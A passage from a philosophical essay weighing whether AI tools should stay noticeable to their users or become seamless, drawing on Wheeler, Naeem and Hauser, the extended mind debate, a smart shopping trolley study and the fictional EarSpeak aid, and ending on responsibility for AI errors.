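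If the sign conflicts with her idea of where the castle is, she can notice the conflict and think about it. Wheeler says that signs are in this sense "poised for critical assessment". Spoken directions from a phone work similarly. A driver hears "turn left", sees that the left turn leads into a river, and does not turn.

Information can be poised for assessment without being assessed. A visitor who has never been to Edinburgh notices the road sign as clearly as a local does, but if a prankster has turned it round, she will follow it in the wrong direction. A local driver catches the error because she knows the city. A noticeable interface gives people an opportunity to use what they know, but it can't give them that knowledge, and someone who is tired or hurried may not take the opportunity.

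Road signs are also useful largely because people justifiably trust them. Drivers rarely question whether a sign is true, and traffic would move badly if they did. People might trust an AI tool that works like a road sign just as easily, but with less justification. Wheeler's model therefore works best where users already have a rough idea of what to expect, so that they notice a wrong verdict without deliberately checking.

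### A noticeable trolley in a real supermarket

Wheeler takes the phrase "sweet spot" from 2013 supermarket research by Vaiva Kalnikaitė, Jon Bird and Yvonne Rogers. They observed that people buying familiar, cheap products rely on shortcuts and consider only a little of the available information. Shopping apps tended to give these shoppers too much detail. The researchers wanted a display that supplied just enough information to be useful.

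Their device clipped onto a shopping trolley. When the shopper scanned a product's barcode, a row of lights on the handle showed how far the food had travelled, with more lights for a longer journey. The colour of the lights showed whether the product was organic. A simple face, smiling or not, showed how the shopper's choices compared with a social norm based on what other people bought.

*How to Nudge In Situ* (Kalnikaitė, Rogers and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper on the device, reported that supermarket shoppers chose products that had travelled less than those they would ordinarily have bought, and that they felt guilty when their whole trolley compared badly with the norm. The Week's *The grocery cart that suggests better food choices* quotes a press report that nearly 75 per cent of users became more likely to choose products with lower food miles.

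Shoppers found the handle intuitive and said it didn't disturb their shopping, although it slowed them down. They scanned and checked the mileage of more alternatives when the face was neutral or negative than when it was positive. Wheeler takes the slower pace as evidence that shoppers could assess what the device showed them, and concludes that the handle works like a sign. But they may have slowed down only because scanning barcodes takes time.

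The study tested whether the display changed what people bought, not whether they caught errors. A display can be very effective at changing purchases whether or not its information is true. To test whether people catch errors, the researchers would have had to display some wrong readings and count how many shoppers rejected them. Food miles are also a poor subject for such a test. Shoppers have little idea how far food has travelled, beyond what the country of origin on the label suggests, so they would seldom have grounds to doubt the lights.

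The extra scanning is weaker evidence of critical thought than it first appears. Shoppers who saw an unhappy face were looking for a better product, and they judged the alternatives by the same device. If its mileage data had been wrong, scanning five more products would only have given them more readings from the same faulty source. They also checked least when the face was smiling, which is the face the imagined trolley would show if it made its most worrying error, wrongly rating a product "healthy".

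*Nudging the trolley in the supermarket* (Todd, Rogers and Payne, 2011), a proposal from the same line of research, describes a study in which researchers told householders how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. When the researchers added an unhappy face for heavy users and a happy one for light users, heavy users cut back further and light users' consumption stayed the same. The faces expressed social disapproval and approval. A shopper who saw an unhappy face may likewise have looked for other products because she felt guilty, without doubting the reading.

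Todd and colleagues describe another experiment that is awkward for Wheeler. Rogers and other researchers put twinkling lights in a carpet near a building's stairs and lift, and hung two "clouds" of spheres in the atrium to show how many people were using the stairs and how many the lift. Over two months, people noticed the displays and often talked about them. Few said the displays had changed their behaviour, but the building's records showed a statistically significant rise in the proportion of people taking the stairs.

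So people can notice a device and still miss its influence on them. A trolley that signals "healthy" at least gives its user a claim she can check and disagree with, which the lights in the carpet did not. But for Wheeler's remedy to work, the shopper must not only see the green light but also recognise, as she chooses, that it is a judgement about to affect her choice.

Todd and colleagues also ask how much information a display should combine. They considered a trolley handle that would glow red or green for the whole load. A shopper could read it at a glance, but she couldn't tell which product had turned the handle red, and one misclassified snack among thirty items might not change the colour at all. A separate colour for each product would make an individual error easier to find, but would give the shopper many more signals to attend to.

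### How far Wheeler's proposal goes

Wheeler exempts many "dumb" devices, such as hammers and doorknobs, from his call for noticeable tools because they don't classify the world for their users. He accepts that transparency may well be a mark of good design in these devices. The fuel display that Norman admired presumably belongs with them, since it follows a simple rule that its designers chose and can check.

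The exemption doesn't obviously cover an AI aid for a blind person, such as the fictional EarSpeak. EarSpeak classifies objects, and its errors could be dangerous, so it is the kind of tool that worries Wheeler. But users of such aids also lose the most if the tool keeps drawing attention to itself. Wheeler says only that AI tools should "sometimes" solicit attention, which allows an exception here but gives designers no rule for when to make one.

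He also recognises that seamless interfaces often work best. His example is Tableau, a program that lets people without specialist knowledge turn complicated data into charts with a few clicks. Tableau will draw any kind of chart the data allow, so a beginner can easily produce one that reveals very little. The researchers Leon Reicherts and Yvonne Rogers added a conversational assistant, played by a hidden person, that prompted users and guided their choice of chart. They concluded that such prompting suits problems that are new to the user, open-ended or poorly defined, and that an ordinary graphical interface is better for people who know what they are looking for or are familiar with the task.

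This finding supports Wheeler's view that interruption can be good design, but it also creates a problem for him. The familiar, routine tasks that suit a seamless interface are the ones in which people pay least attention to their tools. A deep learning network used in such a task can make strange errors while the user isn't watching, a combination Wheeler calls a "perfect storm". He doubts that demands for more intrusive interfaces would succeed when the networks perform so well, which is partly why he seeks a compromise that leaves the task running smoothly. He calls this compromise speculative and under-specified.

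A noticeable interface also can't display reasoning that nobody can extract, so users often have to check a verdict by other means. A shopper who doubts the trolley's green light can read the packet, but a patient who doubts a network's prediction about her heart has no check that simple. She may need a doctor or another test before noticing the prediction helps her.

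## The case for seamless use with a trained sense for failure

A noticeable tool takes a little of its user's attention every time, including the many times when nothing is wrong. Naeem and Hauser think a sense for failure can offer protection while using less of the user's attention, because it takes up attention only when something goes wrong.

They argue mostly through EarSpeak, the fictional earpiece that names the objects in front of its blind wearer. Microsoft's Seeing AI app, launched in 2017, does something similar. EarSpeak is a demanding test case because its wearer can't check by sight whether it is right.

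### Bad tools rarely disappear

Suppose the first version of EarSpeak couldn't detect doors. It was silent in front of both closed doors and clear passages, so its users kept walking into doors. Many went on using their canes. Amna, an early user, never knew which one a silence meant. She had to keep checking her surroundings, so she never stopped noticing the device, and eventually she decided to return it.

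Naeem and Hauser conclude that many unreliable AI tools will never become transparent in use. People will either watch such a tool constantly or stop using it, so they won't accept its errors without noticing.

This works for EarSpeak because Amna learns of each mistake within a second or two, when she walks painfully into a door. The smart trolley could be wrong about one snack in five without its user feeling anything comparable. A program that predicts heart disease could be wrong for years before its users found out. Unreliability keeps a tool noticeable only if people discover the errors, and Wheeler is worried about errors that go undetected.

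### A reliable way to use an unreliable device

In a second version of the story, Amna can't return EarSpeak and doesn't want to waste the money. She decides to believe EarSpeak when it names an object and to conclude nothing when it is silent. At first she has to remember this rule. After a while she follows it without effort, and EarSpeak becomes transparent in use after all.

Some invented numbers show how much the rule can achieve. Suppose EarSpeak names an object on 500 occasions and is right on 490 of them. It is silent on another 500, and the way is clear on only 300 of those. If Amna trusts both the reports and the silences, she forms 1,000 beliefs, of which 790 are true, or 79 per cent. If she trusts only the reports, she forms 500 beliefs, of which 490 are true, or 98 per cent. The rule makes her way of forming beliefs more reliable without any change to the device.

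The drawback of this improvement is that she learns nothing from EarSpeak on the 500 silent occasions, when she needs her cane. The rule also works only for faults she can notice. She can easily recognise a silence, but the ten false reports sound just like the 490 true ones, and no rule of this kind will remove them.

Naeem and Hauser accept that many faults are like those ten reports. EarSpeak might miss one table in every hundred, or call tables "desks". A component might fluctuate at random. The user then sees too few clear failures to find a pattern, and there may not be one.

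### Examining a tool without giving it up

A user has other defences against faults like these. Saira, the wearer who no longer hears EarSpeak's words as words, has relied on it for months when it stops identifying tables reliably. She happens to be a computer engineer with access to its code and data. She studies the device and finds that she has been bumping into tables because EarSpeak is malfunctioning, and that her own senses are fine.

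Saira can do this during a pause in her use of the device. She can even use EarSpeak to read the output of the software she is using to analyse EarSpeak. Similarly, a man can read an optician's report about his own eyes, thinking about them while he sees through them.

The example shows that a fluent user can still think about her tool, but not that she will do so when she needs to. Saira investigates because she has already been bumping into tables. Most people couldn't understand the code even if they had it. And if someone uses EarSpeak to examine EarSpeak, a fault in the device could hide the evidence of that fault.

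### When a failure gets noticed

A failure can also bring the tool back to its user's attention. Saira is standing in her kitchen, facing a table she knows is there, but EarSpeak says nothing. The silence conflicts with what she knows, so she notices EarSpeak as a device that has failed, much as a carpenter notices a hammer when its head comes loose.

People notice when their own senses fail in the same way. Someone walking down a dark city street thinks she sees a lion in the shadows. She knows there are no lions in the city, so she dismisses the idea, and for a moment she notices her eyesight as something that can fail in poor light. Naeem and Hauser see no reason why people couldn't notice an earpiece's failures in this way too.

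But what Saira already knows about a place protects her best where she needs EarSpeak least. She hardly needs it to tell her about the table in her own kitchen. She needs it most in a hotel room she has never entered. If the device misses a table there, she has no memory of the room to alert her, though her hand or cane may still find the table, or a companion may mention it.

### Making a process one's own

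Naeem and Hauser take their standard of responsible use from virtue reliabilism, which holds that knowledge is true belief that a person owes to her own cognitive abilities. Its supporters think reliability alone isn't enough for knowledge, and Palermos explains why in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, using two cases from the philosopher John Greco.

In one example, a man has a rare brain lesion that reliably makes him believe he has one. The belief is true, but he doesn't seem to know it, because from his point of view it has no source and doesn't fit with anything else he believes. In the other, a careless student picks the correct algorithm for a maths problem on a whim. She gets the right answer, but she could just as easily have picked a wrong algorithm. If she made a habit of using the algorithm on problems that called for it, she could learn where it works and where it doesn't.

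Greco's remedy is to require that a process be integrated with the rest of a person's thinking, and he describes integration as "a function of cooperation and interaction". Integrated processes use one another's beliefs, so a bad belief from one tends to cause trouble elsewhere. Palermos concludes that someone who cares about the truth may trust an integrated process without positive reasons, as long as she has no doubts about it, because she would notice if something were wrong. He limits this to reliable processes, so a wishful thinker isn't entitled to trust a process just because he has no doubts.

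Greco also gives an everyday example of this sensitivity. A woman clearly sees a cat asleep on the couch and believes it is there. When something that might be a mouse flashes across the floor, she waits for a better look. She trusts a clear view more than a fleeting one, although she may never have formed an opinion about which is more reliable. A skilled EarSpeak user would have to tell its good reports from its bad ones about as easily.

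Palermos (2021) later used a more detailed account of integration to explain why responsible beliefs are also likely to be true. This connection is plausible for EarSpeak because, if Saira would stop using the device when it failed, the beliefs she forms while she keeps using it are more likely to be true.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard distinguishes true beliefs that are primarily to the believer's credit from those that are only significantly so, and thinks the second, lower standard is enough for knowledge. *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?* (Naeem, 2020) illustrates both standards with Alvin, whose brain lesion gives him true beliefs about the weather. Alvin would meet the higher standard if he read a newspaper article about such lesions and learned that they are reliable. He would meet the lower one if he knew nothing about the lesion but relied on it for ten years and gradually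 became sensitive to its reliability as the rain and snow arrived as he expected.

Naeem lists four conditions for the weaker kind of integration:

- The person genuinely wants true beliefs.
- The process is reliable.
- It has formed working connections with her other ways of forming beliefs.
- There are enough of these connections that she could become aware of evidence against its reliability.

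The last condition determines how much integration is enough. The person herself must be able to become aware of a problem, though she doesn't have to monitor the process consciously. Naeem therefore rejects Clark's proposal that unconscious vetting by the brain can be sufficient.

### Part of the mind, but not yet trustworthy

A tool could be part of someone's mind before that person can use it responsibly. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, call the first metaphysical integration and the second epistemic integration. They illustrate the difference with a story about a man with Alzheimer's disease whose doctors implant a memory chip, the Memoraid, while he sleeps. His family decides not to tell him, and the chip stores and retrieves information so smoothly that he thinks he is using his biological memory.

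If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the Memoraid chip should be part of this man's, since it does the same job. But Carter and Kallestrup deny that the beliefs he gets from the chip are knowledge. He does not know that it exists, let alone that it is reliable, and if it began to fail he might have no defence against its errors.

Naeem and Hauser use the distinction to redescribe Wheeler's problem. The shopper who absorbs the trolley's wrong colours has integrated it metaphysically but not epistemically. Wheeler would keep the trolley noticeable to prevent metaphysical integration. Naeem and Hauser would rather help the shopper achieve epistemic integration.

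Philosophers disagree about how much the second requires. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that the man must at least learn that the chip is supplying his memories, or stop believing falsely that they come from somewhere else. Naeem, discussing a version of the same case, thinks months or years of frequent use could be enough. The stricter view would rule out some hidden uses of AI tools. If someone believed that a colleague had written a summary that a program wrote, she couldn't rely on it responsibly, because she would be wrong about its source, however long she had been reading such summaries.

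### Two routes to epistemic integration

The reflective route starts with learning about the tool. Saira studies EarSpeak's algorithm and training data, follows blogs about how engineers correct such systems, and reads about updates and what makes the device reliable in different conditions. Then she uses it regularly. The beliefs she forms fit with her other beliefs, and she relies on them in further thinking. In time she stops consciously hearing the words and is just aware of a table. She keeps the knowledge she gained at the start, so if EarSpeak began missing tables again, she would realise something was wrong.

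Few users could follow her example. Even the developers of a deep learning network may not know under which conditions it is reliable, or why. Naeem and Hauser point to partial substitutes for this knowledge, in which an expert vouches for the system or its users look at its record.

The non-reflective route requires no understanding of the device at the start. For an EarSpeak user, it would go like this:

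1. She uses EarSpeak often and forms many kinds of belief with it, about doors, chairs and the layout of rooms.
2. These beliefs fit with what she already knows, and she acts on them and reasons from them.
3. Her actions and reasoning give her further beliefs, some of which bear on what EarSpeak tells her next.
4. Eventually there are so many connections that if EarSpeak became unreliable, its reports would clash with something else, and the clash would interrupt her fluent use.

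The interruption may be only a feeling that something is off, and she then has to find out what it is.

Pritchard once allowed an even easier kind of integration, in which a long run of true beliefs is enough, even if the user has little sensitivity to how reliable the process is. Naeem and Hauser set this aside because it would not protect a user whose tool had always worked and then stopped working.

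They want people to pass quickly from fluent use to responsible use, because in between a person relies on the tool without safeguards. The reflective route is quicker, but it delays seamless use. In another version of Naeem's implant story, the doctors explain the device to the patient. He can use it responsibly straight away, but he uses it carefully, and so not yet seamlessly. Someone who takes this route therefore starts by paying attention to the tool, as Wheeler wants, but they and Wheeler disagree about whether that person may ever stop.

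### Giving users something to notice

Naeem and Hauser's first practical proposal is to build reliable tools, which they mention because many companies prioritize releasing quickly. Most of their other proposals are ways to give people defeaters, which are pieces of information that count against a belief or its source.

Experts already have a well-trained sense for failure in their own fields. The cardiologist has used her surgical AI for years and forms beliefs with it automatically, but when it suggests cutting a major vein, her training still makes her suspicious. Naeem and Hauser conclude that only experts should use expert systems, and that societies should go on training experts as seriously as they do now. Continued training matters because the cardiologist's protection comes from skills she acquired without the AI. If she had trained with it from her first day, she might have fewer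 beliefs that could contradict its suggestions.

Chatbots cover so many subjects that nobody is an expert in all of them, so Naeem and Hauser recommend teaching people a little about many subjects. If Faiza asked a chatbot where deep-sea creatures get their energy and it answered that they get it directly from the sun, she could reject the answer because she knows that the deep sea is completely dark. Naeem and Hauser admit that this approach has limits. If the chatbot said that the creatures eat certain rocks, Faiza would probably believe it.

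When users can't judge an answer, they need signs that the source is failing. Naeem and Hauser recommend that AI tools fail conspicuously. If an EarSpeak keeps guessing after some of its functions have failed, its wearer could believe the guesses without checking them, even though the device may look better than one that shuts down at the first sign of trouble.

Shutting down isn't always conspicuous. EarSpeak, for example, sounds the same when it is off as when nothing is ahead. It would have to announce the fault, like C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot that Naeem and Hauser mention because it often tells people it isn't working properly. But a device can announce only the faults it detects, and every component may be working normally when a network makes a strange error.

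EarSpeak could also give a confidence level for each identification, so that its wearer could learn to rely on the ones with high confidence. This would extend Amna's rule to faults less obvious than silence, if the confidence levels matched the device's accuracy. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether people use such information well.

The remaining proposals aim to inform the public. Companies can disclose their trained models, algorithms, data and kind of training, even when nobody can explain a particular verdict. Engineers can study this material and tell the public what to watch for. Wider computer literacy would help people understand the warnings.

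### Pandas and altered road signs

Wheeler's main evidence came from adversarial examples. Naeem and Hauser answer that somebody has to craft these, so a network that fails on them may still be reliable on nearly everything else. Some of the resulting errors would also be easy to catch. If a vision device reported a panda during a walk through the city, its user would doubt it at once.

However, an error with a strange cause can still look ordinary. Small changes to a stop sign can make an AI classify it as a right-of-way sign. A driver who relies on the AI would expect either sign at a junction, so she has no reason to doubt the report. The trolley's wrong green light is just as easy to believe.

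Naeem and Hauser call this a serious problem and offer two answers. If such alterations are rare, the driver's process is still reliable overall, and the occasional false belief is regrettable but doesn't make her irresponsible. If they become common, they should be regulated by law. Drivers already depend on laws against tampering with road signs, and nobody expects them to check each junction for a missing one. A driver in a badly corrupted environment may still believe responsibly, even though she no longer has knowledge.

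The second answer works against vandals, but it doesn't help when a network misreads an untouched sign or an ordinary cereal bar, because there is no tampering to prohibit. Both answers are also mainly about whether the driver is to blame. A blameless driver can still go through a stop sign, so showing that she is blameless isn't enough for a designer who wants to prevent the collision.

### How long the learning takes

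A user who has to learn a tool's faults from experience must first encounter some. If each use has the same independent probability p of producing an error she can recognise, her chance of encountering at least one such error in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tool makes an error in 1 per cent of uses and she can recognise every error, she needs 299 uses for a 95 per cent chance of encountering one. If she can recognise only one error in five, p falls to 0.002 and she needs about 1,500 uses.

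The table applies this to a shopper who checks 30 products a week with a smart trolley. The rates are invented.

| Errors per 100 uses | Errors the shopper can recognise | Uses for a 95% chance of meeting one | Weeks of shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 299 | 10 |
| 1 | One in five | About 1,500 | 50 |
| 5 | One in five | 299 | 10 |
| 50 | One in five | 29 | 1 |

She would also learn little from recognising one error. At the rate in the second row, she would need 5,000 uses on average to recognise ten, which would take more than three years of shopping. Meanwhile, she gains fluency from the 99 in 100 uses that go well. The user of a good tool therefore learns to stop noticing it much faster than she learns to notice its faults.

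This is less damaging to Naeem and Hauser than it may seem. Saira can be surprised by a missing table in her kitchen without having come across one before, because she knows the kitchen. Their standard also requires only that a person be able to notice when her process stops being reliable. The last row of the table describes such a collapse, and the shopper would probably see a sign of it within a week. But if the error rate rose only from one in 100 to five in 100, she would have about a 40 per cent chance of shopping for three weeks without recognising an error. When she did recognise one, she might dismiss it as a fluke.

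So users can learn to notice large failures and errors that conflict with things they know well. This sensitivity gives them little protection against a single plausible error from a tool that is otherwise working normally.

Designers could speed up this learning by planting known errors, much as airport scanners sometimes project false images of suspicious objects. EarSpeak might have a practice mode in which the wearer tries to catch false descriptions at home, since planting them while she was crossing a road would be reckless.

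### After a software update

An update can change which errors a tool makes without changing how it looks or sounds. Users' knowledge of the device may then be out of date, but their knowledge of the world still applies. Saira still knows where her kitchen table is, so if a new version of EarSpeak missed it, she would be as surprised as she was when the old one did.

Suppose an update lets EarSpeak detect doors, so that 490 of 500 silences are now right, but makes its object names worse, so that only 400 of 500 reports are right. Amna still trusts the reports and ignores the silences. The share of her beliefs that are true falls from 98 to 80 per cent, and the rule that made her a responsible user now leads her to trust the reports when the silences are more reliable. She follows the rule without thinking, so she is unlikely to reconsider it until she has been misled several times.

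Naeem and Hauser mention updates among the things that Saira reads about, but don't discuss how an update affects a process that someone has already integrated. Their principles suggest that people integrate a way of using a device, not the device itself, so users may have to redo part of that work when the model changes substantially. If the supermarket replaced the trolley's network twice a year, a shopper who needed 50 weeks to encounter one recognisable error would probably never learn the faults of any version. Disclosure would have to include what each update changed, and designers could reasonably make the tool noticeable for a while afterwards.

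### The exception for subtle errors

Naeem and Hauser concede that some errors are too subtle for anyone to detect during transparent use, and that AI tools prone to "a sufficiently large number" of them should stay noticeable to the user.

This position concedes much to Wheeler. *The reappearing tool* asks designers to reconsider transparency only in "some cases", and his later paper looks for a point between transparency and intrusion. Naeem and Hauser notice this shift and complain that he doesn't explain how to find that point, which their own proposals partly try to do. For example, EarSpeak could stay unobtrusive when its confidence is high and hesitate audibly when its confidence is low, so that users notice it when they have reason to. Wheeler and his critics still disagree about the default, since he would make designers justify letting a deep learning tool disappear, whereas Naeem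 and Hauser would make them justify keeping it noticeable.

The exception is hard to apply because users can't count errors they don't detect, so somebody has to measure the errors before release and after each update by comparing the tool's output with the truth. Keeping the tool noticeable also helps only with errors an attentive user could catch; Faiza, for example, could pay close attention to her chatbot and still believe that deep-sea creatures eat rocks.

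It is also unclear how many errors are "sufficiently" many. A trolley that is right 99 times in 100 would mislead a shopper who checks 30 products a week about 16 times a year. She might reasonably accept that because the trolley makes shopping easier. But a chain with 100,000 such customers would show about 30,000 wrong colours a week. An error rate that the shopper tolerates therefore looks large to the chain, and it would alarm both if the device were choosing medicines instead of snacks.

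## Does it matter whether the AI counts as part of the user's mind?

Wheeler wants noticeable tools partly so that users can catch errors. He also thinks that a tool can be part of someone's mind only while it is transparent in use, so if a shopper keeps noticing the trolley, its classifications would not become her own unconscious beliefs. This second reason for making tools noticeable fails if a tool can be part of someone's mind even while they notice it, as several philosophers now think.

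### Looking at one's own brain

Facchin begins the argument against Wheeler's premise with a story about the brain, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the story, the Pentagon sends Dennett to retrieve a buried warhead whose radiation damages only brain tissue, so surgeons first move his brain to a vat and connect it to his body by radio. Dennett looks at the brain through the glass and asks whether it is his. When he switches off its transmitter, he collapses.

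Dennett is attending to his brain, so on the usual definition it isn't transparent to him. But it is still part of his mind, since he couldn't look at anything without it. Facchin adds a real example, neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a display of it. If a brain can be part of the mind while its owner watches it, then by the parity principle a notebook or an AI tool can be too.

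People also attend to the tools in some standard examples of extended thinking. To multiply 398 by 72 on paper, someone might write down 796 and 27,860 and then add them. The page works as a temporary memory, and she has to look at the figures to use it. Players of the video game Tetris find out where a falling block would fit by rotating it on the screen and watching it closely, which saves them from rotating it in their heads.

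Andrada doubts that skilled people stop paying attention to what they are doing, and gives the example of a classical guitarist who thinks about his movements while he performs. Not everyone finds their own body transparent, either. The philosopher Iris Young described how some women in industrial Western societies experience their bodies as a burden. It would be odd to require a notebook to be less noticeable to such a woman than her own body before it could count as part of her mind. Andrada also discusses teenagers who talk through speech-generating devices, 15 to 25 times more slowly than people ordinarily speak. If tools had to feel like unaided thought to extend the mind, these devices might not qualify, because using them takes time and effort.

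The most damaging objection comes from Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), who treat the mind as a mechanism in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*. A piston is part of an engine because of what it does there, regardless of how anyone experiences it, and they see no reason to treat the parts of a mind differently.

Suppose a pen breaks during a long multiplication. The writer notices the pen, and it stops being part of her calculation. Wheeler would say that it stops being part of the calculation because she notices it. Smart and colleagues say that both happen because the pen no longer writes. They also imagine an Otto who has no experiences but behaves exactly as the original does. His notebook would still explain why he goes to 53rd Street, so it is hard to see what the experience of transparency would add.

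On their account, transparency usually accompanies mind extension but isn't a condition of it. When someone uses pen and paper fluently, other people say that she can do long multiplication. If she struggles, they look at how she is handling the method and hesitate to credit her with the ability. So when an outside resource has become part of someone's abilities, people ordinarily see her using it fluently, and fluent use tends to be transparent.

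### Noticing a tool while seeing through it

Naeem and Hauser oppose Wheeler on design but defend his premise. In *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, they argue that the critics have misunderstood transparency. On their view, transparency depends on how a person uses a resource, and she can use it transparently while also looking at it.

If a scientist is watching a scan of her own brain on a monitor, and the monitor switches to a scan of somebody else's brain, she thinks about a different object but uses her own brain just as before. So she was using her brain transparently all along, and the same goes for Dennett. A practised wearer of the camera-and-vibration device could also see the device in a mirror while still seeing with it.

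Someone's use of a resource isn't transparent if she has to rely on facts about the resource to get her result. A beginner with the device feels a pattern on her forehead and works out that there must be a chair ahead, while an expert is just aware of the chair. Naeem and Hauser think this contrast shows why transparency is necessary. The beginner draws conclusions from the device as she would from any other object in the world, so they think it can't also be part of what she perceives with.

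The scientist could treat her brain in the same way, by watching its alpha waves on the monitor and trying to suppress them. Her brain would still be part of her mind, because a single resource can take part in several processes and only this process lacks transparency. Naeem and Hauser similarly suggest that a Tetris player, who attends to a block when she slots it into place, may be using the computer transparently when she rotates the block to see whether it fits. They concede that only further experiments could provide evidence for this.

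Their reply answers the story about Dennett's brain and may also cover the multiplication. They distinguish what a representation is about from the physical thing that carries it, so they could say that the writer attends to the numbers and not the ink. But the argument about parts is harder for them to answer. The beginner's experience shows where the boundary of her mind seems to her to be, and she could be mistaken. We don't decide whether a brain region is part of someone's memory by asking her how it feels, and Smart and colleagues can reasonably ask why a device should be judged that way.

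The defence causes almost as many problems for Wheeler's proposal as the objections do. Suppose the trolley chimes whenever it shows a colour. The shopper hears the chime, looks at the handle and takes green to mean "healthy", just as she did before. She has noticed the trolley, but by Naeem and Hauser's standard she may still be using it transparently, so its verdict could still be part of her mind. To keep the verdict out, the interface would have to make her reason that the trolley is showing green and is usually right about cereal, so this bar is probably healthy. That takes much more effort than the slight awareness Wheeler hopes for.

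How long a tool stays part of the mind also matters. On Wheeler's view, a mind grows when a tool becomes transparent and shrinks again when the tool attracts attention. But Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even while his notebook is shut, because of what he is disposed to do with it. Naeem and Hauser point out that if extension depends on dispositions, a tool that someone normally uses transparently can remain part of her mind when she occasionally notices it. In that case, an interface that caught her attention once an hour would not prevent extension.

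### If the mind stops at the skin

Even if the extended mind thesis is false and no tool is part of anyone's mind, the shopper still goes home with the wrong snacks, so Wheeler's practical argument holds either way.

He loses the claim that she had the false belief before she looked, but this has little effect on the design question. To use invented numbers, if the supermarket stocks 20,000 products and the network is wrong about 1 per cent of them, the shopper could have 200 false beliefs on the extended view, most of them about things she will never pick up. On the embedded view, she acquires a false belief only when she accepts a wrong colour, about 16 times a year at the rate of shopping assumed earlier. On either view, the errors she never encounters don't affect her shopping.

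The embedded view may even make Wheeler's proposal easier to understand. If a belief forms when the shopper looks at the handle, an interface that gets her to think at that moment could prevent it. Experiments can show whether such an interface works without settling where her mind ends.

Whether the AI counts as part of the user's mind matters more for how other people may treat the user's tools. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment could sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink discuss the implications in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*. For example, Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos have suggested that deliberately destroying a phone that is part of its owner's mind could be as wrong as attacking the owner's brain. By the same reasoning, a company that suddenly replaced an AI model might be altering its users'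 minds without asking them.

Such protections would be hard to apply. A cloud company that wanted to avoid interfering with its customers' minds would have to know which files were part of those minds. Clowes and colleagues point out that to find out, the company might have to monitor how people used their files, which would itself threaten their privacy.

Some philosophers use moral reasons to decide whether a tool is part of its user's mind. *Moral Reasons Not to Posit Extended Cognitive Systems* (2022) replies to Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza, who think that the extended and embedded views have reached a stalemate and prefer the extended view because they consider it more progressive and inclusive. It criticises four of their arguments, including the arguments that the extended view offers people better protection and better treatment. *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*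 (2023) opposes two similar arguments, one of which is that the extended view is better at giving people with learning difficulties credit for what they can do.

Farina and Lavazza are right that the choice of theory could affect how people treat one another. But good consequences would be a reason to act as if the extended view were true, not evidence that it is. Lawmakers can also protect people without adopting a theory of the mind. If a blind woman depends on her EarSpeak, they could forbid anyone to switch it off for that reason, whether or not it is part of her.

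The extended view may also have a drawback for the people it is meant to help, because if a device's abilities belong to its user, its mistakes would seem to be hers too.

### Whose mistake is it?

Clowes and colleagues illustrate this drawback with Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system to assess candidates. The system turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. If the system is only a tool, responsibility seems to fall on its developer, whose software influenced her. If it is part of her mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and people are normally responsible for what they decide. Likewise, an architect who designs a building with computer software gets the credit for it, rather than the software's creator.

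But the location of a fault doesn't settle who is to blame for it. A driver is to blame for a crash caused by worn tyres he ignored, even though the tyres aren't part of his mind, but not for one caused by a first, unforeseeable seizure in his own brain. In Janet's case, it matters more whether she had any sign of the bias, whether the developer tested for it, and whether either of them could have stopped it.

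Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, also separate the question of what makes up a cognitive system from that of what makes up a responsible agent. They cite Clowes and colleagues themselves as saying that the largest questions about responsibility and manipulation remain the same whether or not the device counts as part of the user's mind. They ask instead how a device affects its user's capacities. On their account, a responsible agent can choose freely, can use moral reasons to work out what she ought to do, and is able and motivated to act on her conclusion.

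An AI device can supply such a capacity or damage it. In one of their invented cases, Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet identifies emotions for him, and he becomes responsible for how he behaves in situations he couldn't understand before. In another, Jari buys a memory enhancer that starts feeding him vivid memories of things that never happened. He begins to base moral decisions on them, which weakens his standing as a responsible agent.

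Telakivi and colleagues are inclined to count Riku's helmet as part of the agent and to treat Jari's enhancer as suppressing an existing agent. This fits the two stories, but the same reasoning could let users claim a tool's successes as their own and blame its failures on an outside influence, so that they never have to answer for anything. Telakivi and colleagues partly guard against this by asking whether the user chose to adopt the device and knew the risks.

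### A false claim in a published article

Suppose a medical researcher, Marta, has used an AI assistant for years and no longer thinks about where its summaries come from. She reads in one of them that a drug prevented strokes in a trial, when the trial found no effect. She could open the trial report with one click, but she repeats the claim in a review article without checking it, and a clinic starts prescribing the drug.

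Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025), in *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, argue that handing over part of their intellectual work to AI enhancements doesn't reduce researchers' responsibility for mistakes in the finished work, but that the group that designed, marketed and sold the enhancement may sometimes share it. These claims are consistent as long as responsibility isn't a fixed amount to divide up. If the company knew about a flaw in Marta's assistant and kept quiet, it would deserve blame too, but Marta would still be responsible for publishing a claim she hadn't checked.

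If a colleague had told her about the trial, she could at least have named someone who had vouched for the result. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine can't take the colleague's place. Asserting something is an action, and they think only a moral agent can give reasons by asserting something. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, so nobody can hold it responsible for whether its outputs are worth believing. They conclude that such outputs can justify a belief only if a person accepts responsibility for them.

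*The Testimony Gap* therefore describes an epistemic responsibility gap, in which a claim circulates but nobody vouches for it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* finds a similar problem in how people talk about chatbots. People can hardly avoid saying that a chatbot claims or promises something, and these words imply the kind of commitment that people normally have to honour. Unless the company has vouched for the summary, Marta is the first person in the chain to assert the falsehood.

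### When nobody could have known

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, discuss a different gap, in which someone suffers harm and nobody is to blame. They define a strange error quite narrowly, as one that would strike people as wildly wrong if they knew the truth and that is set off by something in the input they either can't notice or would think irrelevant. Such errors can be engineered, but some ordinary photographs also produce them. In their medical example, a network diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of an inscrutable pattern in the data.

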